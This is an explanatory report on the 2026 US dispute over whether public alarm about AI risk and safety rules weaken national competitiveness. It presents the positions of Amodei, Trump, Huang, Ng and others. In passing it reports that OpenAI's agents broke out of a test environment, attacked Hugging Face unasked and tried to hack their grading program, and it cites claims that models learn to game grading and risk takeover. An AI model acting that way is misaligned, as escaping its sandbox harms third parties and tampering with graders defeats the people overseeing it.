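# Does alarm about AI risk harm national competitiveness? The calls to tone it down, the replies and the evidence

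## What the dispute is about and how it arose

Some executives, officials and commentators, most of them American, argue that frightening talk about artificial intelligence (AI) harms the country where it takes place. They say it scares the public, public fear leads to heavy regulation, and regulation lets rival countries, above all China, take the lead. Others reply that the warnings are true and that a country can act on them without becoming much less competitive. *Alarm* here means any public statement that stresses severe harm from AI, from mass job loss to human extinction, whether or not the statement is true. The argument is several years old, and in September 2026 the US president, the Speaker of the House and the heads of the largest AI companies all joined it within about a week.

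### The exchange of September 2026

Jacob Coxon announced on social media that he was quitting Anthropic, after three years of researching how to train AI models there and, before that, at its rival OpenAI. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, dates the post to Monday 7 September, while TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) dates it to the following day.

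Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time two people who were staying backed the one who left. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. AFP's *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026) carried his estimate to newspaper readers in India. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic and wrote in a personal capacity, said that companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The timing was awkward for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. OpenAI was planning its own offering and told reporters that week that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful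 than its best public one.

President Donald Trump dismissed the fear of extinction on Thursday 10 September, as he left Dallas, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Two days later, on Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," wrote Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, pointing to AI's growing part in building its own successors and to a July cyberattack by a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, another AI company. He proposed three steps:

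- Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that someone other than the company can check its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone and at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult, and Stanciuc reports that Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate.
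- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, agreed the same day and said his company would match the commitment. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote, in a post quoted by ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, also agreed. The three companies build most of the American models in dispute.

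Trump answered on Sunday 13 September from his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he allowed for some guardrails but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" whom he did not name. The same day Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told two television programs that Congress would not take the lead on AI safety. On Monday 14 September Trump went further on social media. He wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity was "a HOAX", and that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" that pleased only China. He said the one guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Both men were speaking weeks before the midterms, and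 data centers had become a campaign issue in both parties.

On 29 September Trump hosted the companies at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page safety accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a light-touch text with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, and no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding". Two weeks earlier he had called the danger a hoax, but he now accepted outside checks on it, provided that the companies ran them. Amodei signed and told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, treated the matter as settled. Trump also ordered federal agencies that day to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI".

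### Language, debate and rules

People on both sides of this exchange moved freely between three different things: alarming language, open debate about safety, and binding rules. Hubinger's 10 percent is an example of alarming language. Open debate is broader and often duller, and includes companies publishing test results and reporting incidents, and researchers arguing with officials about what to do. Binding rules are laws or orders that carry penalties for companies that break them.

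Alarming statements, regulation and incident reporting can affect competitiveness separately, so harm from one does not necessarily mean harm from the others. A frightening interview may put people off using AI even in a country that never passes a law regulating it. A testing requirement may delay a product even if nobody has made alarming claims about AI. An incident report written in unemotional technical language can help a rival company avoid the same accident, with little harm to whoever wrote it.

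In his interview with CNN, Johnson accepted a voluntary slowdown of AI but opposed a mandatory one. Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, quotes him on the company leaders who wanted to go slower: "If they want to slow that down, that's fine." He asked them to work out the right balance with Congress, but said, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us." He addressed alarming language separately, saying that Americans should not panic, as Phifer (2026) reports in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*.

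Johnson's reasoning has a gap, though. If going slower lets China catch up, it does so whether Congress or the companies choose the pace. A law differs in that it binds companies that would rather not slow down, and legislators may find it hard to undo. Those are reasonable worries, and Johnson voiced a version of them when he said that Congress understands the technology less well than its builders do. But they are worries about clumsy law, and they would apply even if China had no AI industry. Amodei also had not asked for a moratorium. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

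Trump's posts about a conspiracy "against AI and Data Centers" group together a researcher's estimate of the risk of extinction, a chief executive's plan for evaluators, and a town's opposition to a nearby data center. Yet Superville and Tang trace much of the local resistance to lost farmland, water supplies and rising electricity bills, which would concern residents even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

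Amodei (2026) objected to one style of alarm about AI risk while raising a good deal of alarm himself. In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he told readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way, and complained that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. By November he was asking for legislation.

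### The terms of the argument

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model considered dangerously new one year can be considered outdated two years later. A rule limited to frontier models applies only to the few companies that can afford to build them.

*Competitiveness* is a country's ability to develop, sell and use AI as well as or better than its rivals, and those three abilities don't always rise and fall together. A limit on the pace of training affects development. American export controls on chips are meant to hold back development in China, but they cost Nvidia sales. Public fear first affects use, which economists also call *adoption*, because a hospital that distrusts AI will not buy it, whichever country built it. Politicians seldom say which ability they mean. Reuters' *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated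 concerns over AI* (2026) reports that Trump wants the United States to remain the industry leader, which could refer to any of the three, although the Associated Press reporters at Doonbeg understood him to mean development.

The *race narrative* is the account in which the United States and China are competing for AI leadership and one of them will win. A short version is "Whoever wins AI wins". People who call for caution tell it too. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment" and that their present task is largely to avoid squandering the advantage they have. Anthropic's models compete with Chinese ones, so the company has a commercial reason as well as a political one to say this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Donald Trump therefore both believe in a race, but they disagree about how much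 caution the United States can exercise without losing its lead.

*Regulatory capture* is the shaping of rules by the companies they govern, to those companies' benefit. Trump asked on 14 September when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. He was mocking their business sense, but according to the theory of capture, industry leaders ask for rules that their companies can survive and smaller rivals cannot. A company worth a trillion dollars can pay for a permanent team of outside evaluators, which a start-up may be unable to afford. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of seeking such rules. Whatever his motive, his wish for competitors to coordinate their pace with the government's approval is the sort of proposal that attracts this accusation.

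*Preemption* means that a national law or order overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. It has become a large part of the American dispute because Congress has passed no general AI safety law and states such as California have written their own. The word "moratorium" can be confusing because it has been used for two different proposals. In 2025 it usually meant a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop. When Johnson refused a moratorium in 2026, he meant a freeze on AI development.

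### From the 2017 plan to the letters of 2026

People who describe AI as a race between countries have been able to cite an official Chinese plan since July 2017, when China's State Council set out to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Over the next five years, American policy dealt mostly with research funding and, from October 2022, with keeping advanced chips from China, with little discussion of extinction.

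The dispute arose in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Elon Musk signed it, and launched xAI that July. In May Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and several hundred researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The same month, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a federal agency should license the most capable models.

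These signatories' views were closer to those of their profession than the headlines suggested. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI advances would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. These answers are guesses about an unprecedented event, so they show how widely researchers shared the worry but are weak evidence of how large the danger is. Amodei now thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

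The political mood changed in 2025. Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office, and within a week American technology shares fell in response to a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Companies changed their positions too. Altman, who had asked senators for licensing two years earlier, told them in May that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the American lead. Amodei later wrote that he had expected something like this because the tone of 2023 and 2024 had made a backlash inevitable.

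Alarm about AI risk returned in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented as a warning of civilization-level damage. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei then compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July, as did a letter in which employees of the leading AI companies asked for the means to slow automated AI development. Stanciuc counts 1,134 signatures and Nolan more than 1,300.

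By the summer of 2026, people warning about AI risk could cite a real event, the Hugging Face attack, whereas the warnings of 2023 concerned systems that nobody had built. Amodei concedes that the attack hurt no one and did little economic damage. His claim that a stronger swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months is an extrapolation from it.

By November, Amodei had moved from asking for a slower pace to outlining a statute, and a dispute that had begun with a researcher's frightening sentence was now about binding rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

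### Three positions and what divides them

Trump and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, believe that alarm weakens the country. Huang, whose company would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed, agreed with the president by telephone on 14 September that there was too much alarmism. Others think the warnings are true and the burden of the rules acceptable. They include Amodei, Coxon and Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, who called for "decisive action now" as the midterms approached. A third group distrusts the companies altogether and says they use both the race and the threat of catastrophe for their own ends. Some people belong to two of these groups. Coxon fears extinction, but when he describes Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first", he is also saying that they use the race as an excuse.

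Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that evidence can at least narrow:

- Does alarming language change what people think of AI, or whether they use it?
- Do rules slow a national AI industry, and if so, is it development, sales or use that suffers?
- Is China close enough behind, and running for the same prize, that caution could cost the United States its lead? Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and reckons that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. Johnson plainly thinks a moratorium would cost far more, though he gave no figure.
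- Do the people who speak of catastrophe, or of a race, gain commercially when others believe them?

Whether the warnings are true is a harder question, and opinion polls and trade figures can't settle it. But it affects how much every other answer matters. If Hubinger's estimate is even roughly right, a country could give up a good deal of market share to reduce the risk and still be better off. If the things Trump's "negative forces" bring up really "won't happen", even a 1 percent loss is too much.

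## The case that alarm weakens a country

Critics of alarm rarely spell out how a frightening sentence in an interview could end up costing a country its lead. Put together, their remarks describe four steps:

1. Alarm makes the public trust AI less.
2. People and companies that distrust AI use it less and put less money into it.
3. Frightened legislators pass broad rules.
4. Rival countries that are less afraid pull ahead, in building AI or in using it.

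Either distrust or law can harm competitiveness without the other, so pointing out that Congress has passed no general AI safety law answers only the part of the argument about law.

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia earns more as people build and use more AI, made this case repeatedly between January and September 2026. Others have argued for particular steps in it, often with better reasons.

### From frightening words to distrust

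At the start of the year, Huang said on the *No Priors* podcast that "very well-respected people" had done a lot of damage with an end-of-the-world narrative. He complained that "90% of the messaging is all around the end of the world", according to Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. The figure seems to be his impression, since he cited no count and an Nvidia spokesperson declined to elaborate. He also acknowledged that it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either side entirely.

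In March, Huang said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026) that polls showed AI becoming less popular in the United States. He asked readers to imagine electricity or the internet losing popularity while it was still spreading. His interviewer, the technology analyst Ben Thompson, suggested that even careful speakers might do harm because popular communication simplifies what they say. An audience that hears a carefully qualified worry about one risk, he said, comes away with a general fear.

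Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the online AI school DeepLearning.AI and invests in AI start-ups, blames organized campaigns. His letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* describes a large study in which a British group tested messages designed to raise alarm about AI. The claim that AI will cause human extinction largely failed. Messages about AI in warfare and about the environment did better, and messages about job loss and harm to children also moved people to act. Ng respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he thinks they are wrong. He objects to groups that survey the public to find out which fear works and then spread it.

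If talk of extinction mostly fails to persuade people, as this finding suggests, the "end of the world" messaging Huang complains about can't be the main reason for AI's falling popularity. Ng himself suggests other reasons in his letter, including businesses that hired too many people in the pandemic and now blame AI for layoffs it didn't cause. Those businesses are raising alarm too, but they are doing it to excuse their own decisions, without prompting from any campaign group.

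### From distrust to less use and less investment

Huang gave his most concrete example in an interview with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological strength. He imagined graduates whom gloomy forecasts had discouraged from becoming software engineers just when the country needed more of them. According to *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’* (Ma, 2026), he distinguished a software engineer's task, which is writing code, from the purpose of the job, which is to solve problems and find new needs. He said AI makes the task cheaper, and he expects demand for software to grow so much that companies will hire more engineers. He called the forecast that AI would eliminate half of entry-level jobs "ridiculous".

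A shortage of that kind would be slow to fix because engineers take years to train. But the example supports the case against alarm only if the forecast is wrong. If AI does take over most programming, a student who listened to the warning and trained as a nurse instead will have chosen well.

By July Huang had extended the point from students to the whole economy. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reports that he called predictions of human extinction and of the loss of half of American jobs "complete nonsense", and said that scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger. A country whose workers and companies avoid AI could own the best models and still benefit less from them than a rival with worse ones.

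His claim about investment is harder to reconcile with his other remarks. In January he said that pessimism was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer as well as more productive. If so, alarm defeats its own purpose. Yet in March he told Stratechery that Nvidia was planning for "a very, very big year" and another after it, and that the industry couldn't double anything because power, chips and the rest were all close to their limits. An industry in that state is limited by supply rather than by a lack of willing investors. He most wanted land, power and buildings for data centers to be provided faster. Those often need local permission, so public hostility could hold back investment there even when money is plentiful.

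Investors reacted on Monday 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace. American technology shares slumped on concern that spending might slow, and Nvidia's fell 3.4 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). One day's prices can't show a lasting loss of investment. The fall also reflects worry that the companies might spend less on chips, which is different from customers distrusting the product.

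### From fear to broad rules

Huang told Stratechery that he was surprised by "how deep the doomers were integrated" in Washington and how their messages affected policymakers' thinking. He said that people were inventing stories to frighten officials who don't understand technology very well. In July he asked policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives, and when Axios asked whether he feared that the administration could overcorrect, he said yes. He could point to June, when, as Fortune (2026) reported, the Trump administration moved from a light-touch approach to a stricter one and put export controls on Anthropic's latest models, after which Anthropic shut off all public access to them. But the administration acted over security concerns, and Trump dismisses talk of an AI takeover, so the episode shows that a government can severely restrict AI companies without accepting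 the most alarming predictions.

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains why rules based on fear might be worse than other rules. He writes in CSIS's *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence* that governments are restricting AI "based on predictions of potential harm, not actual harm". A company then has to spend money guarding against something nobody has observed and can't show that it has done enough. Lewis expects the burden to deter small, new companies most. He adds that officials' promises to respect innovation don't make up for the risk, presumably because investors have to plan around what the law allows officials to do.

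David Moschella made a similar case in June 2023 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which, like CSIS, takes money from technology companies. He was responding to the one-sentence statement on extinction that Amodei and Sam Altman had just signed. In *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism*, he cites Covid-19 as a lesson in the danger of making big decisions quickly and under pressure. He argues that governments should start with existing laws in areas such as health care, finance and privacy, wait to see which problems turn out to be real, and regulate those. Huang similarly said in September that companies should answer to existing laws before lawmakers write new ones for AI.

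Ng instead distinguishes between laws on using AI and laws on developing it. A law against using AI to defraud people restricts only fraudsters, but a law on how companies may train models affects every later use, including harmless ones. Ng fears that a single state could pass such a law and hold back development across the country or even the world. He therefore supports federal preemption of state rules on development but would let states regulate their own use of AI.

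Waiting for actual harm makes sense for small, frequent mistakes, such as those of a biased program for screening loan applications, but it works badly for a harm that a country might not recover from. Lewis and Moschella avoid this difficulty by treating such harms as fantasy, and Moschella wrote that AI turning against humans "remains the stuff of science fiction". Three years later, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. That was far from a takeover, but the escape of AI agents from a test is now one of the "actual problems" that Moschella had asked governments to concentrate on.

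### From rules and distrust to a lost lead

Huang told Stratechery that Europeans invented much of the technology of the last Industrial Revolution and "we just took advantage of it". He fears that this time Americans will invent AI and watch others use it.

This is a claim about use, which differs from what most politicians mean by the AI race. Huang describes AI as five layers (power, chips, infrastructure, models and applications) and thinks the United States should try to win each of them separately. He also wants Chinese developers to build on American chips, so that their free, openly published models run best on American equipment when they spread abroad. On most accounts of the race, the United States would be losing if a Chinese model beat every American one. Huang would see that as a loss in the model layer that might also bring sales of American chips.

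Lewis offers Europe as a more recent example. He says European rules on digital technology since the 1990s have held French and German growth to a fourth of the American and Chinese rates and are the reason the European Union "lacks both tech giants and unicorns" (start-ups worth over $1 billion). Both claims are too strong. Europe has SAP, Spotify and the French AI company Mistral, among others, and China and the United States have grown at such different rates that a single figure for both is not very informative. Aging populations and scarce venture capital also hold Europe back.

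Moschella is one of the critics, but a remark in his article weakens this step. Because researchers share their work globally, he doubted that any country could keep a decisive edge in AI unless others deliberately dropped out, and he added that China surely wouldn't do so. On that view, a modest delay in the United States would do little harm, since there was no decisive lead to lose, and only something close to withdrawal would be a disaster.

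### Technopanics

An older literature on panics about technology lies behind these complaints. In a 2013 law review article, Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at free-market research institutes, used "technopanic" for an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology, especially one that young people use, and "threat inflation" for the exaggeration that feeds it. He argued that such panics lead to rules that forbid things before anyone has shown harm, and that they draw attention away from more serious risks. Thierer would rather let people try new technologies and adapt when something goes wrong.

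Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, applies the idea to AI in her newsletter, *AI Panic*, where Ng found the British message tests. While Thierer mostly describes a reflex that societies repeat, she describes a campaign with donors and messages that its organizers test on the public in advance. That affects the remedy, because a reflex may fade as people get used to a technology, but a well-funded campaign can change its message when the old one stops working.

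Lewis makes the argument from failed predictions most bluntly. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he writes that fear of AI follows a long line of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". His examples include a magazine's announcement in 1964 that the age of famine had begun, and warnings in the 1970s that the earth couldn't support 4 billion people, though it now supports twice as many. He also mocks a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, noting that Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years.

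The last example is a poor one. Seven million is the count of officially reported deaths, and the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million in 2020 and 2021 alone. Someone who warned in 2019 that a terrible pandemic was coming deserved more attention than he got. Lists like this also leave out warnings that people acted on, such as the one about the ozone layer, which began to recover after governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals destroying it. And because people have to be alive to compile a list, every forecast of human extinction on it will have failed, whether the risk was large or nil.

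The record of past forecasts is better evidence about jobs, where predictions can be checked against what happened. Huang often cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who once advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because AI would soon replace them. Hospitals still need radiologists. This is a fair reason to discount confident forecasts about particular professions, including Hinton's, but it is much weaker evidence about whether developers can control their models.

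### The comparison with nuclear power

Ng's strongest example of the harm fear can do is nuclear power. He says oil companies worked for years to make people afraid of it, and overblown safety concerns then stifled reactor construction. Other fuels supplied the power instead, and by his account their pollution caused millions of premature deaths and a great deal of extra carbon dioxide. He wants to prevent fear from holding back AI in a similar way.

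The death toll is plausible. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, two climate scientists, estimated in 2013 that the world's nuclear plants had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971, mostly by replacing coal. Two or three times as many reactors would have prevented millions of deaths. Ng gives no source for his claim about oil companies, and coal competed more directly with nuclear power to generate electricity. But his main point, that public fear of nuclear power left people breathing smoke from a deadlier source of energy, doesn't depend on the oil companies' role.

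The usual reply is that accidents turned people against nuclear power at least as much as rhetoric did. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, one at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and three melted down at Fukushima in 2011. Italians voted against nuclear power the year after Chernobyl, and within months of Fukushima, Germany's government decided to close all its reactors. Cost mattered too. American utilities were canceling reactors in the mid-1970s, before any of these accidents, as building costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected.

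Three Mile Island also suggests that more caution could have protected the industry from losing public trust. President Carter's commission of inquiry found that a senior engineer at the reactor's supplier had studied a similar malfunction at another plant, where operators had made the same mistake. Thirteen months before the accident, he wrote a memo urging that operators receive clear instructions to prevent a repeat, but none followed. The commission also found that years without harm to the public had turned a belief that the plants were safe enough into a conviction. After the accident, the industry set up its own body to inspect plants and share lessons from mishaps, but much of the damage to public trust had already been done.

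Accidents and rhetoric probably worked together. Three Mile Island released little radiation, and most studies have found no clear effect on health, so the reaction was out of proportion to the harm. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a reactor accident, had opened in American cinemas twelve days before the accident. Ng is right that a frightened public can make a small accident very expensive. But an industry has much more control over its accidents than over films and campaign groups, and the warning in the memo might have prevented this one.

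### Telling a warning from a scare

Huang distinguishes between warning people and scaring them. At Nvidia's annual conference in March, someone asked him how Anthropic could have better handled its contract negotiations with the Pentagon. "Warning is good, scaring is less good," he said, as Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026) reports. That same week he told Stratechery that genuine concern was different from "creating rhetoric that scares people". This gives speakers little help in telling which they are doing, because a speaker with genuine concern can still terrify an audience, and some accurate statements are frightening however calmly anyone makes them.

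Huang came closer to stating a criterion on 23 September, when the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein asked him on his podcast about Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes societal collapse. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," Huang replied, and he called for people to be "evidence based". Scribner (2026) notes in *Enough predictions* that Hinton himself had called such estimates a "wild guess" the month before.

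Evidence is a reasonable standard, but neither Hinton's number nor Huang's meets it. Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that a few days earlier Huang had told CBS there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. That is a more modest claim than saying AI will never cause a catastrophe, and most people would agree that the world is unlikely to end that year, but no research yields a figure of zero. A detailed account of how OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment would easily meet the standard, even though it might frighten readers more than any percentage.

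Ng instead tests whether people who argue against AI hold a consistent position or promote whatever worry seems likely to sway the public that month. This test is useful for deciding whom to trust, but it doesn't limit the harm he fears, because someone who has sincerely predicted extinction for twenty years passes it and may scare away as many customers as a cynic.

The critics would do better to judge the statement rather than the speaker. The public and Congress can check a warning that describes how a harm would come about and what evidence would count against it. Jacob Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" gives them very little to check. Yet Huang praised Coxon's "great courage", which suggests that even he doesn't judge warnings by how frightening they sound. If Thompson is right that audiences hear only the fear, more careful wording may help officials write better laws without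 making AI more popular.

### Whether the warnings have to be false

The four steps don't depend on whether the warnings are true, because a true statement that makes people distrust AI slows its use just as a false one does. On its own, the argument shows that alarm does harm. Concluding that people should be quieter requires a further claim, either that the warnings are false or that they do more harm than good.

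Huang mostly takes the first way. If the chance of catastrophe is zero, warning people about it has no benefit, and any harm the warnings do is too much. The zero matters so much to his case because, if he allowed even a 1 percent chance, he would have to ask how far public warnings reduce it and weigh that against the sales and engineers the country might lose.

One version of the argument is that the warnings may be true, but speakers should tone them down because loud warnings make it harder to get anything done. Someone who takes the danger seriously could accept this. Huang hinted at it in January, when he said that fear was keeping money away from work that would make AI safer, and again in March, when he predicted that scaring people would cause a backlash. Amodei himself thinks that the sensational tone of 2023 and 2024 made a backlash inevitable. This version leaves plenty of room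 for speaking openly, and the dispute becomes one about which tone works.

### What Huang told the companies in September

At the All-In Summit, an investors' conference in Los Angeles, Huang advised AI companies to slow down or stop for a while "if they feel that their company is out of control". He has never said that they should ignore danger for the sake of the race. Scribner (2026), *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, and Stanciuc (2026), *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*, both date the advice to 14 September at the summit. The headline of Dina (2026), *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, dates it a month too early, which makes the change that followed look slower than it was.

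Four days after the summit, CBS released an excerpt from its interview in which Huang gave his 0 percent and said the industry should go as fast as it can, irrespective of anyone else. Dina read this as a hardening, close to the opposite of the earlier advice. The full interview, broadcast on 20 September, makes the contrast look smaller. Huang called concerns about safety legitimate and said, "We should go as fast as we can ..." But his attitude to the people giving the warnings had hardened, and he now called them irresponsible and suspected them of ulterior motives.

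On 23 September he went further than most of the people he was criticizing, telling Klein that if AI companies say they cannot contain their experiments, "the answer is that we have to shut the labs down". *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) also reports that he backed outside safety auditors and expected companies to shift most of their effort from building capabilities to checking them, as he says Nvidia does with chips. Amodei had also asked for outside evaluators, but he wanted the companies to slow down rather than close.

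Huang and Amodei therefore both accept that a company should slow down when it can't control its models. They disagree about whether it can do so alone. Klein cited the July letter in which employees of AI companies said that competition keeps each company from slowing down by itself. Huang rejected this and said that nobody was pushing the companies to release untested products. That seems to conflict with his warning to the United States, which assumes that a country falls behind if others move faster. The two positions could be consistent if the law treats companies and countries differently. Huang told Klein that a company that ships an unsafe product faces civil and possibly criminal liability. That liability could deter a company from rushing, but no court can impose it on a country.

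## The case for warning openly and accepting rules

People who defend open warnings about AI give three independent reasons. Voters and legislators need to know about a danger before they can act on it. Safety rules can increase the use of AI, because people use products they trust. And a serious accident would hurt the industry more than caution would. Dario Amodei wrote the fullest defense in four essays between January and November 2026. His company, Anthropic, would have to obey the rules he proposes and might gain from them. Some of his sharpest critics share his fears and think he asks for too little.

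### What OpenAI's agents did in July

Those who warn openly about AI risk point mainly to the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke in without being asked to. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program grading their work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation in late August.

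Amodei separates what the agents were able to do from what they tried to do. His forecast that a stronger swarm could soon do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage assumes that behavior stays as bad while abilities grow, and that defenders don't improve much. OpenAI has every reason to fix its agents' behavior, but Amodei says that milder incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. The journalist Alex Shultz notes in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026) that OpenAI disclosed six more cases of worrying behavior in mid-September. A pattern across several companies would be a stronger argument for new laws than one company's problems in a single week.

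### Warnings as information

The companies that build frontier models know far more about them than outsiders do. If their staff keep quiet, Congress hears mostly from people with models to sell. Jacob Coxon made this point in a post when he resigned from Anthropic. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces the post, in which he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, the public has been hearing less alarm than insiders feel, the reverse of Jensen Huang's complaint. Outsiders can't check what Coxon heard in private, although two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed him.

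Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. In November 2026, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told the same audience that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. His reason was that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Other researchers can test that explanation, and the July agents' attempt on their grader fits it. The three-year timeframe is Christiano's judgment, and legislators can't work out from his explanation why it should be three years rather than ten.

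In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says he warns about jobs to give governments and companies time to adapt, and denies that he wants to be a "prophet of doom". He suggests insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs, and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. If such measures worked, his forecast would turn out wrong and he would look like an alarmist, which makes it hard to judge people who give warnings by their forecasting record alone.

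He also doubts that silence would calm people. He thinks the hostility to data centers is largely an outlet for broader economic fears, and he expects those fears to keep appearing in unexpected places until politicians address them directly. But residents who complain about a local data center may really be objecting to the data center itself. Either way, fewer interviews about extinction wouldn't do much to win them over.

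A warning stops informing people if they treat it as a sign of party or temperament. This was partly why Amodei objected to "doomerism" in January. He says its loudest proponents called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". He thinks they helped to polarize the issue of AI risk, leaving legislators unable to agree on anything. He wanted calmer language so that the warnings would work, which shows that a person can dislike doom-laden language without thinking the danger is small.

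His own language isn't always calm. In the same essay, he describes the arrival of powerful AI as "a rite of passage" that "will test who we are as a species" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September he called the July agents a "fanatically devoted collective". A reader who had seen only those phrases could reasonably mistake him for one of the people he criticizes.

### Rules as a source of trust

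Huang says that frightening talk makes people distrust AI and use it less. Defenders of rules answer that inspections may do more to restore trust than reassurance from executives. Airline passengers, for example, board aircraft they know nothing about because they believe someone competent has checked the plane.

Federal inspections gave European governments a reason to lift their bans on American pork when exporters' assurances had not been enough. Around 1880, Italy, Germany, France and other European countries began to ban the meat, citing a parasitic worm. Exporters insisted for a decade that it was safe, with little success. In 1891 Congress had federal inspectors examine pork for export under microscopes, and Italy, Germany and France lifted their bans before the end of the year. Bargaining over tariffs also helped, since Germany wanted to keep selling sugar to the United States.

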